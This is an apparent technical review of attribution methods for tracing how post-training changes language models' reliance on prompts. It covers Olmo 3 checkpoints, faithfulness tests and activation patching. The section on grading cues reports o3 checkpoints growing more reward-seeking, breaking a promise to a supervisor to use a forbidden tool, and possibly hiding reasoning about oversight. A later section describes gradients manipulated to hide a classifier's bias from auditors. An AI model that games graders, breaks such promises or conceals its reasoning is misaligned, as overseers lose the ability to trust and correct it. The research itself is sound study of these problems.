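Annotators must judge whether a set of scores explains a failure. Two annotators initially agreed on 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. After they discussed the categories, their agreement on EvalPlus, the only benchmark with a reported second round, rose to 88%. Hindsight could still affect both annotators, since someone who knows that the model wrongly used a comma may consider almost any score for "commas" too low. Researchers could test for this by mixing in successful responses without telling the annotators which were which.

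### The masking test

A more objective test is to mask the highest-scoring tokens and see whether the error disappears. Tan and colleagues did this for 60 failures across the four benchmarks, masking tokens one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, until the model no longer preferred the wrong token.

| Attribution method | Average number of tokens masked | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
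| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP, an earlier relevance method | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The relevance methods clearly found influential tokens sooner than the gradient did. In the itinerary example, the gradient gave its highest scores to words like "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both relevance methods favoured "not allowed" and "commas".

But the test counts any change away from the wrong token as a success, even if the new token is also wrong. The input also includes the answer written so far, and masking the word just before a comma could easily change what comes next. The table has no row for randomly chosen tokens, which would show how often masking removes an error by chance. The test also evaluates each model separately, so it can't show whether the difference between two models' scores is accurate.

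### Olmo 3 from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

To study the effects of training, Tan and colleagues switched to Olmo-3-7B-Think. They collected IFEval failures from a reference checkpoint 1,000 steps into supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then scored the same token pairs, in the same fixed responses, at eight later SFT checkpoints, one checkpoint after DPO and three from RLVR.

They then added up the relevance for each segment: the instruction (here, only the constraint, such as "not allowed to use any commas"), the query (the rest of the task) and the answer so far. In the table, a fall means a segment supports the right token more, or the wrong token less, than before.

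| Part of training | Change in relevance |
|---|---|
| SFT, steps 1,000 to 2,000 | The largest fall, mainly in the query and answer |
| SFT, steps 8,000 to 10,000 | Another clear fall, again mainly in the query and answer |
| SFT as a whole | A steadier fall in the instruction |
| End of SFT to DPO | A further fall in all three segments |
| RLVR | Small changes |

The researchers conclude that early SFT made the model pay more attention to the task and rely less on continuing its own answer. They give two reasons for the small effect of RLVR. IFEval tests instruction following, which they consider more of a target for SFT than for RLVR. SFT also came first, so it may already have corrected most of the errors.

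The first reason is doubtful for Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues designed its post-training data, including the data for reinforcement learning, to cover instruction following as well as maths, coding and conversation. They also report gains at every stage.

The second reason is more convincing, but it means that the sample is poorly suited to measuring the effect of RLVR. The sample contains only errors that the model made at step 1,000, so it misses errors that first appeared later, and RLVR may have corrected many of those. To measure the effect, an analyst should collect failures from the checkpoint just before RLVR.

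The test may also have excluded the behaviour that RLVR changed most. The researchers turned off thinking mode for IFEval, so models answered without first reasoning at length. If they did the same with Olmo 3, the test left out its extended reasoning. They checked the effect of this setting on Qwen3-0.6B, where 16 of 21 IFEval cases received the same annotations with thinking on. But that check covers only one small model and can't show what RLVR did to Olmo 3's reasoning.

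### Would the scores have fallen anyway?

Some improvement is expected because the researchers selected cases that the early checkpoint got wrong. To see how large this effect could be, suppose the logit difference in each case has a stable part, which varies across cases with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each checkpoint adds its own random fluctuation, also with standard deviation 1. If we select cases where the first checkpoint's difference is above 1, they average 1.83 at that checkpoint but only 0.92 at any other. The average halves even though training has had no overall effect.

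In this calculation, the entire fall happens between the first and second checkpoints. Tan and colleagues also found their largest change there, so selection may explain part of that change. Selection is less likely to explain the falls between steps 8,000 and 10,000 and after DPO, although it could produce a more gradual decline if fluctuations persisted from one checkpoint to the next.

A second problem is that the relevance scores are derived from the logit difference. The method divides that difference among the tokens, so total relevance tends to fall whenever the difference falls. The match isn't exact, because AttnLRP loses some relevance in the process and the researchers rescale the scores. Still, they treat it as an important finding that relevance and logit differences fell at the same points, but this is mostly what the method should produce.

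The new information is in how the total is divided. Here are two ways, with invented scores, in which a model might stop using a comma:

| | Instruction | Query | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +2 |
| After training, version A | −3.5 | +0.5 | +1 | −2 |
| After training, version B | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |

Both versions correct the error and lower the total by 4. In version A, the model avoids the comma because of the instruction. In version B, the instruction still has no influence, and the model has only become less likely to put a comma after these words.

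The large falls during SFT look more like version B, since they came mainly from the query and answer. The steadier fall in the instruction segment is better evidence that the model had learned to use the constraint. Deleting "You are not allowed to use any commas" and running the later checkpoints again would test this directly. If they still give "and" the higher probability, the instruction isn't needed to explain the correction.

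The change after DPO also appears in the rescaled scores, so it is harder to explain as only a rise in confidence. But the result comes from a single training run, and the number of failures included in the average is unreported.

Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared models of different sizes. They scored the token pairs from Qwen3-0.6B's IFEval failures again in the 1.7B and 4B models. The larger models corrected most of the errors, and relevance fell in all three segments. In the instruction segment, it went from zero or slightly positive in the smallest model to clearly negative in the larger ones.

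The researchers then separated the errors that the larger models corrected from those they didn't. Relevance was negative in every segment for the corrected errors and barely changed with size for the others. The researchers take this as evidence that the larger models improved for the right reasons. However, an error counts as corrected when the logit difference favours the right token, so total relevance in that group should be negative almost by definition. The change in the instruction segment is more informative, because an error could have been corrected without it.

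### Reinforcement learning changes few tokens

Another possible explanation for the small changes during RLVR is that reinforcement learning affects only a few tokens in each response. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR on mathematics. One used the SimpleRL recipe, and the other used DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows larger changes.

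The team had each trained model answer problems from the AIME mathematics competition. At every position in those answers, they used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the trained model's next-token probabilities with the pretrained model's. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning of the same pretrained model changed the probabilities at many more positions.

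Even where the models differed, the model trained with reinforcement learning usually favored a token that the pretrained model already ranked highly. Its top-ranked token was among the pretrained model's top three at over 90% of these positions for SimpleRL and over 80% for DAPO.

To test whether these few differences mattered, the team let one model write the answer but took the next token from the other model wherever the two diverged by more than a set amount. They stopped after a fixed number of swaps and let the first model finish. The table gives approximate results for the 2024 competition and counts only swaps that changed the token.

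| Model writing the answer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed | Share of answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Pretrained | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| Pretrained | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Pretrained | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

With 38 tokens from the SimpleRL model, the pretrained model matched the SimpleRL model's accuracy. Giving the SimpleRL model 29 tokens from the pretrained model removed its gain. On the 2025 competition, only 13 tokens raised the pretrained model's accuracy from about 5% to over 14%, exceeding the SimpleRL model's own 12.7%.

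These results follow partly from the method, because a model that follows the trained model wherever the two disagree will behave much like the trained model. The small number of disagreements is surprising, as is the gradual change in accuracy as the number of swaps increased. Most of the tokens swapped in during the reverse test looked reasonable in context, yet they led to worse solutions.

### Why an average can miss the change

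An attribution study that averages over every response token could easily miss changes like these. Suppose reinforcement learning changes the model's choices at 40 of a response's 1,000 tokens, and a clause in the prompt gains 1 point of influence at each of them, for a total of 40. If the clause's score also drifts up by 0.05 at each of the other 960 tokens, that adds 48 points, so more than half of the total shift comes from tokens where training hardly changed the model's choices. If the clause instead gained influence at some of the 40 tokens and lost it at others, those changes could also cancel.

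Tan and colleagues avoid averaging over the response by explaining a single token. But they choose the token where the early checkpoint made an error, which isn't necessarily where reinforcement learning had an effect. A better design for RLVR would first find the positions where the predictions of the models before and after training differ most. The target score could then be the logit of the later model's top-ranked token minus the logit of the earlier model's top-ranked token. A sample of positions where the predictions are similar would be a useful comparison.

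Results from a smaller model also suggest analyzing the final answer separately from the reasoning steps. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B during RLVR on school mathematics problems. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal states as input, to tell early checkpoints from late ones. The probe scored 0.93 at the final answer token (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) but close to chance on the reasoning steps. The model's accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there may have been little change to find. A probe also doesn't measure the influence of the prompt.

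The reasoning may also have little influence on the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments that cut the reasoning short and measure how the model's answer changes. RLVR didn't generally make the answer depend more on the reasoning, and for some tasks the answer was effectively fixed before the reasoning began. These experiments remove reasoning and leave the prompt alone, but they are another reason to check that the reasoning affects the answer before tracing the influence of prompt tokens through it.

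*Correlation or Causation* (2025) examines more directly what models rely on. It compares Qwen2.5-3B with checkpoints after 600, 1,000 and 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and concludes that this training improved the causal structure of the model's reasoning. It distinguishes genuine from spurious features of a problem, which is broader than scoring each word of a prompt.

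### Do models respond more to information about grading?

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores highly, so a model might learn to look for clues about grading. If it did, a line in the prompt such as "hidden tests will check this code" should gain influence on the model's output during training. Researchers have tested related predictions on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve capabilities and preceded any safety training.

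OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, describes a question-answering task in which the prompt tells the model that it is being evaluated. One version states that scoring above a threshold will block the model's deployment, and the other states that scoring below it will. In attribution terms, switching between the versions is an ablation that replaces a phrase with a meaningful alternative.

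During training, the model's written reasoning came to show much more awareness of the evaluation, but only when a high score would block deployment. Both versions of the prompt state that the task is an evaluation, so that information alone can't explain the difference. The model seems to have become more sensitive to the consequences of its score.

However, the researchers measured what the model wrote about the evaluation, which may differ from what determined its answers. In another test, the model reasoned increasingly about oversight during training, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. In a task about falsifying records, the share of responses that discussed oversight or grading fell from 54.9% late in this stage to 2.7% in the released model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the model had stopped thinking about these things or had only stopped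 writing about them. Changing the information in the prompt and measuring the effect on the final action would help distinguish these possibilities.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained the information into the model instead, because a model might not believe an odd claim about its grader in a prompt, or might recognise the claim as a test. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they accept that prompt experiments can sometimes detect reward-seeking but consider them unreliable for measuring it.

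Their method works as follows:

1. Write thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and training manuals, which state that the grader rewards one behaviour and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint on these documents.
3. Fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
4. Give both copies the same task and compare how often they do what the grader supposedly rewards.

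In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can't finish the work without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents state that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents state that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap is about 0.7 in log-odds for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. A second honesty test gave a similar result. The gap is more reliable than either rate alone, because both sets of documents discuss honesty and may have made the model more honest in general.

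The researchers also tested preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, on four checkpoints and 14 sets of tasks. On average, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents gave conflicting preferences for two of these other authorities, the gap between the two changed much less. This control makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at learning from documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

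To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three main tests, it wrongly found that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already tended to favour the grader.

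These results are good evidence that o3 became more responsive to beliefs about its grader, at least in the tested tasks. They aren't prompt attributions, because the two copies receive the same prompt and the information that distinguishes them is in their weights. The prompt has no phrase about grading to score, so attribution could only show whether other words, such as "promise", affect the two copies differently.

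Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily increase a model's response to every kind of cue. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) covers 16 post-training checkpoints of Olmo 3 and compares prompts with and without a harmful framing. The effect of the framing rose and fell during training, with no consistent direction. The two language models that judged the outputs agreed on only 69% of them on average, so the study could have missed a modest trend.

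Olmo 3 would suit a direct test because its checkpoints are public, unlike o3's. An analyst could add a line about grading to a set of coding prompts, replace it with a neutral line of similar length, and measure the change in the log-odds of two possible actions at each checkpoint.

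## How often do attribution methods mislead?

Tan and colleagues' comparison of Olmo 3 checkpoints assumes that AttnLRP is about equally accurate for every checkpoint. An attribution method's error rate depends on what its scores are meant to predict, but some published results are poor. On a benchmark where the right part of the prompt is known, four common methods ranked it first only slightly more often than chance when the model reasoned before answering. In another experiment, researchers moved most of a classifier's gradient attribution onto an irrelevant word while changing at most 2% of its predictions.

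### Testing faithfulness

Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful if its scores predict the effect of changing the input (*agreement*) and the changed inputs are of a kind the model was trained on (*validity*). They argue that gradients fail the first condition, because the effect of a tiny change to an embedding doesn't predict the effect of removing a word. Ablation fails the second when it produces damaged prompts.

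To test agreement, analysts often draw a *deletion curve*. They remove pieces of the prompt, starting with the highest-scoring, and plot the target score after each removal. A steep fall counts as faithful. An *insertion curve* starts from an empty prompt and adds the pieces in the same order, so a steep rise is better. Two related measures use only the k highest-scoring pieces:

comprehensiveness = f(whole prompt) − f(prompt without the top k)

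sufficiency = f(whole prompt) − f(top k only)

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both treated as signs that an attribution is faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that tests of faithfulness aren't equivalent, and these two disagree about the updated model in the medical example. For "mild chest pain", integrated gradients give +1 to "chest pain" and −1 to "mild". Deleting "chest pain" leaves the target score at 0, so comprehensiveness is 0 and the attribution looks unfaithful. But it looks faithful when tested for sufficiency, which is −2 because "chest pain" alone scores 2, more than the whole prompt.

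Each test also favours some methods over others:

| Test | What it assumes | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, comprehensiveness | The model handles damaged prompts much like normal ones | Ablation that fills gaps in the same way |
| Insertion, sufficiency | A few pieces can produce the output without the rest | Methods that measure effects from an empty prompt |
| Sum of the scores | The right total indicates the right division | Complete methods, which pass automatically |
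| Planted answer | The model really uses the planted text | Ablation, if the task is impossible without that text |
| Randomised weights | Scores should change when the weights do | Noisy methods, whose scores change anyway |

Leave-one-out picks the piece of the prompt whose removal lowers the score most, so no method can beat it on the first step of a deletion test that removes the same pieces in the same way.

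Removing text can also have little effect because the model doesn't need it. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), researchers removed sentences that attribution methods scored highly, had the model write a new text, and used a second model to judge whether it still supported the original statement. On a set of biographies, removal had a limited effect whichever method chose the sentences, because the model could write plausible text from memory. Methods that simply match words did better when the researchers used cosine similarity as the similarity measure, which rewards overlapping vocabulary.

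"Soft" tests hide part of each token's information at random, keeping more of the information in tokens with higher scores. A method whose scores are high on average therefore keeps more of the prompt, which makes comparisons between methods unfair. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of information. The same correction would help when comparing two models, since training may raise the average score.

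### A prompt with one decisive example

Ye and colleagues built prompts in which one part should matter most. Each prompt contains worked examples and then a question. Nearly all the examples fit two rules, and one decisive example rules out one of them:

| Example | Rule A: add two letters | Rule B: double the letters |
|---|---|---|
| aa → aaaa | Fits | Fits |
| hh → hhhh | Fits | Fits |
| vvv → vvvvv | Fits | Doesn't fit |
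| i → ? | iii | ii |

They wrote five tasks of this kind and a simple lookup task, in which the model must return the value the prompt lists for a key. Each task had 360 questions. In the five ambiguous tasks, each rule was correct half the time, and the decisive example could appear anywhere except first.

The six pretrained models were Llama 2 7B and 13B, Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B, and Mistral 7B. The researchers fine-tuned them with LoRA on almost every task so that they would use the decisive example, and analysed only correct answers. An attribution succeeded if the decisive example had the highest score or, on a looser measure, one of the two highest. The looser measure allows for a model's need to compare the decisive example with another one to identify the rule. With ten examples, guessing succeeds 10% of the time on the stricter measure and 20% on the looser one.

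Input erasure, a form of leave-one-out, generally did best. Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm usually did best and integrated gradients came last on all six tasks. Ye and colleagues plot most of these success rates without giving exact numbers. They report that no method worked consistently across tasks and models. Some methods often failed even on the lookup task.

They suggest integrated gradients did badly because a point halfway between zero and the prompt may no longer represent the same task. The comparison also put integrated gradients at a disadvantage, because it explained only the right answer's probability, while the other three methods used a contrastive target that compared the right answer with the answer under the other rule.

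Gradient methods tended to do worse on the larger Gemma 2 models. Asking the model which example had helped it most was more effective with larger models but less effective with longer prompts. On Gemma 2 2B, the gradient methods did as well or better with more than ten examples, although a random guess was less likely to be right.

Even input erasure often failed, so Ye and colleagues removed the decisive example and checked what Gemma 2 2B answered:

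| Task | Correct without the example, one rule | Correct without the example, other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Verb or object | 100% | 0% |
| Position or odd one out | 98.0% | 0.5% |
| Add or multiply | 34.5% | 65.5% |

On the first two tasks, the model had a default rule. When that rule was correct, the model answered correctly without the decisive example, so erasure could give the example a score near 0. Arguably, that score is right and the benchmark is wrong to assume that the model needed the example. This could affect half the questions on the verb-or-object task. If erasure ranked the decisive example first whenever the model needed it and ranked the examples at random otherwise, the decisive example would come first only 55% of the time.

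The methods did worse when the model reasoned first. Ye and colleagues tested this with the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B on the add-or-multiply task, attributing only the final answer:

| Method | Decisive example ranked first | In the top two | Share of attribution on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input erasure | 11.3% | 17.4% | 82.1% |
| Gradient norm | 12.4% | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| Gradient times input | 14.9% | 29.8% | 23.0% |
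| Integrated gradients | 8.9% | 22.7% | 42.9% |
| Guessing | 10% | 20% | |

Some of these low rates may correctly describe the example's direct influence, since the example can also act through the model's reasoning. But the methods also disagree about how much the model relied on its reasoning, with shares ranging from 23% to 82% for the same model and task.

### Randomising the weights

A model with random weights has not learned its task, so its attributions should differ from those of the trained model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests whether they do by replacing a network's weights with random values, either all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or one layer at a time, and comparing the attributions before and after. A second test compares the attributions of a model trained on the correct labels with those of a model trained on shuffled labels.

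According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two methods for explaining image classifiers, failed because their *saliency maps* hardly depended on the model's weights or training data. A saliency map shows the importance of each pixel. Guided backpropagation discards negative values during the backward pass.

This also compares a model before and after its weights change, but the change is drastic. A method that misses it would probably show almost no shift after fine-tuning, whatever the model had learned.

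Some gradient methods pass the randomisation test. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), all the methods that left the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights on images. For integrated gradients on an Inception image model, the rank correlation with the original scores fell almost to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised. But randomising the weights may also make gradients noisier, and noise lowers the correlation too, so even a method that returned random numbers would pass.

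The result of a randomisation test also depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with models trained to recognise only one of them. Both ordinary and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in the trained models and gave visibly different maps for random ones, so the randomisation test gave no reason to prefer either method on these tasks.

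### Gradients trained to mislead

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) trained a small "facade" network to give every answer the same probability while having large gradients on chosen words. They then merged it with a BERT classifier by adding the two networks' outputs. The facade dominated the merged model's gradients, while the original classifier still determined its predictions.

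Adding 0.01 · sin(1000x) to a model's output changes the output by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by up to 10.

The table shows how often the first word of the text received the highest attribution when the facade targeted that word. "Gradient" here means the absolute value of gradient times input.

| Task | Gradient, original | Gradient, merged | Integrated gradients, original | Integrated gradients, merged |
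|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3% | 99.5% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.6% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Question answering | 0.5% | 49.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Surgeon or physician | 5.8% | 97.4% | 1.0% | 2.9% |

The merged model made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time on sentiment and 98% of the time on the sentence task. The surgeon-or-physician classifier was heavily biased by gender, and the same technique could hide that bias from an auditor who relied on gradients.

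Integrated gradients was much harder to manipulate. Wang and colleagues point out that the method must give the same scores to two models with identical outputs, and these models had nearly identical outputs. The method was easier to manipulate when they first fine-tuned the original classifier to have small gradients. The first word then received the highest score in 47.8% of the sentiment examples but only 5.6% of the sentence pairs.

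If the original classifier is the reference model and the merged one is the updated model, the gradient method shows an enormous shift even though behaviour hardly changed. Using log-probabilities wouldn't prevent this. They fix the problem Srinivas and Fleuret identified with changes shared by all logits, but Wang and colleagues attributed the loss, which those changes don't affect. Wang and colleagues also deliberately manipulated small classifiers, so their experiment doesn't show that ordinary post-training distorts gradients this much.

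### When methods disagree

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* reports that some methods identified a small set of tokens that was enough to preserve the output, while others identified a broad set whose removal did more damage. An analyst could reasonably prefer the first kind of method for finding tokens that are sufficient for the output, and the second for finding tokens that are necessary.

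Agreement between attribution methods can also be weak evidence that they are right. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that methods satisfying the usual axioms, including completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar attributions. If integrated gradients and Shapley values agree, it may be partly because they share these assumptions. A deletion test or a planted answer would be a more independent check.

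*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns equally good models that rely on different features, which can happen when two features carry much the same information. A single ranking of the features then can't match every model, stay the same across models and still place one feature above the other. A shift in attribution between two training runs may therefore reflect an arbitrary choice between "chest pain" and "my chest hurts", even if the attribution is right for each model. Repeating the training with other seeds would reveal this.

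### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear attribution methods can be no better than guessing at predicting how a model responds to changes in its input. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

Suppose a function f has a single input x, which is currently 1 and has a baseline of 0. Completeness requires the attribution to x to equal f(1) − f(0), regardless of f's values between 0 and 1.

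- Model A computes x, which rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- Model B computes 1.5x until x reaches 0.8 and its output reaches 1.2. Its output then falls with a slope of −1, so it is back to 1 when x is 1.

The attribution of x is 1 in both models, but raising x slightly from its current value raises model A's output and lowers model B's. The plain gradient shows this difference, but the attribution doesn't. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because when a model sums separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function.

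The general theorem shows that, for any two ways a model might behave near the current input, there are models that behave in those ways but have the same attribution. If an analyst uses the attribution to decide which behaviour a model has, the worst-case success rates for the two behaviours can't add up to more than 100%. Always giving the same answer also achieves a total of 100%, because it is always right about one behaviour and always wrong about the other.

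The proof assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes under study and that the models are flexible enough to include functions like model B. It describes the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For a simple family of random polynomials, the sign of the attribution differed from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

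They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight tabular and image datasets and tested whether attribution methods could predict if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if small changes to the feature mattered at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing on both tasks. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, could do better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

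Words aren't continuous quantities, but Bilodeau and colleagues write that a similar proof works for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. Suppose "mild" has an attribution score of −1 relative to a baseline that deletes it. Replacing it with "severe" could raise or lower the target score, and the −1 doesn't show which. An analyst can still measure the effect of deletion itself. If the prompt and the baseline differ only in "mild", completeness makes its attribution score equal to that effect.

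Attribution shifts have the same limitation, because a shift in integrated gradients is itself a complete and linear attribution of the difference between the models. Two updates could produce the same shift for "mild" but change the model's response to "severe" in opposite ways.

Evidence from a language model's internal features also suggests that the direction of an effect is harder to recover than its size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions for 116 internal features with the effects of changing those features. With a linear probe, SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects and −0.05 with their direction. The probe's own weights did better on direction, at 0.41. These features aren't prompt tokens, so the figures may not carry over, but a shift in a token's attribution from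 −0.5 to +0.5 is meaningful only if the method gets the signs right.

### How researchers have responded

Contrastive targets make the attribution question more specific, but they don't make up for a method that divides credit poorly among tokens. Ye and colleagues used contrastive targets for three of their four methods and still found frequent failures.

Better propagation rules address that division. In Tan and colleagues' masking test, removing an error took fewer than half as many masked tokens with AttnLRP as with the gradient. Walker and Ewetz improved on direct attribution by up to 30% on question answering and listing facts and 37% on maths problems, as measured by two tests based on deletion curves. These results are good reasons to prefer the newer methods. They don't give an error rate, though, because a deletion curve can show that one ranking is better than another, but not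 that either is right.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then choosing a method that can answer it. A plain gradient reliably shows whether a sufficiently small change to an embedding matters. To find out whether changing "mild" to "severe" would change the advice, the analyst can edit the prompt and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues found that repeated runs like this can outperform more complex attribution methods once the question is precise. Testing thousands of possible replacements takes a lot of compute, so attribution remains useful for choosing which ones to try.

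### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A comparison between two models doesn't need perfect scores. If each score is the effect the analyst wants to measure plus an error, then

measured shift = true shift + (updated model's error − reference model's error)

An error that is the same in both models cancels. Suppose the true effect of "chest pain" is 3 in both models:

| What the method does | Reference model | Updated model | Measured shift |
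|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.5 in both | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Detects half the effect in both | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Detects half in one and 80% in the other | 1.5 | 2.4 | +0.9 |

In the last row, training has changed only how well the method detects the effect, but the result looks like a gain in influence. If the true effect had fallen from 3 to 1 and the method detected half of it in both models, the measured shift would be in the right direction but half the true size (−1 instead of −2).

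Random errors don't cancel either. If they are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each model, the error in the shift has a standard deviation of about 0.71. An error that size might not matter for a score of 3, but it could easily hide a shift of 0.5.

Ye and colleagues' results include examples of both kinds of error. On some tasks, every method except gradient times input favoured examples near the beginning or end of the prompt. If training doesn't change this bias, it cancels out when the analyst compares the same prompts before and after training. But on three of the six tasks, the methods found the decisive example less often in the original pretrained models than in the fine-tuned ones. Ye and colleagues emphasise that the overall pattern of results was similar before and after fine-tuning, which supports their comparison of methods but doesn't explain the lower success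 rates. The pretrained models may have used the decisive example less, or the methods may have been worse at detecting its influence.

An analyst can check a suspected shift by replacing the phrase in the prompt with a plausible alternative and running both models again. If the attribution of "chest pain" fell by 2 relative to "knee pain", replacing "chest pain" with "knee pain" should change the updated model's target score by 2 points less than the reference model's. If the original outputs were saved, this takes one extra run of each model.

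## Does a shift in attribution reveal a changed mechanism?

An attribution shift can correctly identify a word that gained influence without showing what training changed inside the model. The scores describe how the output depends on the prompt, and very different internal computations can produce the same dependence.

### Same scores, different computations

The updated model in the medical example computes 2c − 2mc. A *blocking* network could do this with an early layer that detects "mild" and stops the signal from "chest pain" from reaching later layers. A *subtracting* network could pass the signal on at full strength and subtract 2 in its last layer when "mild" is also present. Both networks compute the same function, so integrated gradients and leave-one-out give the same attributions for both.

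The two networks need different repairs. Switching off the last layer's subtraction would bring back the urgent advice in the subtracting network. The blocking network has no subtraction to switch off, and the signal doesn't reach its later layers.

The opposite mistake is to see many changes where training made only one. Suppose a model's score for urgent care is

max(0, 3c + 2s + w − t)

where c, s and w are 1 if the prompt mentions chest pain, shortness of breath and sweating, and t is a constant that a late layer subtracts. Training raises t from 0 to 5 and changes nothing else. For a prompt with all three symptoms, integrated gradients from an empty prompt give:

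| | Reference model, t = 0 | Updated model, t = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Target score | 6 | 1 |
| "chest pain" | 3 | 0.50 |
| "shortness of breath" | 2 | 0.33 |
| "sweating" | 1 | 0.17 |

Each of the three symptoms loses five sixths of its attribution score after post-training only because the model has become less likely to raise an alarm. The layers that recognise the symptoms work exactly as before. The scores could fall in the same way if the model had learned to disregard each symptom separately.

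### Activation patching

Researchers can study what happens inside a model by changing its internal states and watching the output. *Activation patching* does this by copying a state from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model continues with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome". The researcher reruns the Colosseum prompt, but replaces the state at one layer and position with the state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the copied state was enough to cause the change.

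To study the effects of training, researchers keep the prompt the same and copy states between models. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) does this one layer at a time between a pretrained model and a preference-tuned one. Its target score is the log-probability of a preferred response minus that of a dispreferred one, with both responses fixed. Because this target is contrastive, an analyst could use both attribution and patching to explain the same score.

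Patching can distinguish the blocking network from the subtracting one. If we copy the reference model's state from just before the last layer into the blocking network, the signal from "chest pain" returns and the score rises. The same patch changes little in the subtracting network, which already had that signal and whose last layer still subtracts 2.

Patching between models can also show that training strengthened an existing mechanism instead of building a new one. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) cites Prakash and colleagues (2024), who used this method to find that fine-tuning on mathematics had strengthened the original model's mechanism for keeping track of entities.

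### The medical fine-tuning experiment

Ciaperoni and colleagues combined prompt attribution with patching on the same pair of models, which makes theirs the fullest published case. They report the most detailed results for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers. They fine-tuned it on bad medical advice and trained a placebo model with the same settings on good advice. They gave all three models 93 prompts describing urgent situations and used a keyword search to check whether each response recommended urgent care.

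| Model | Recommended urgent care | Change from reference, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 29.0% | | |
| Updated (bad advice) | 10.8% | −18.3 | −29.0 to −8.6 |
| Placebo (good advice) | 36.6% | +7.5 | −4.3 to 18.3 |

The updated model's rate is 25.8 points below the placebo's, so fine-tuning on medical text doesn't fully explain the fall. The reference model was already rather bad at giving urgent advice, although a keyword search can miss advice phrased in ways not on its list.

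### What the attribution showed

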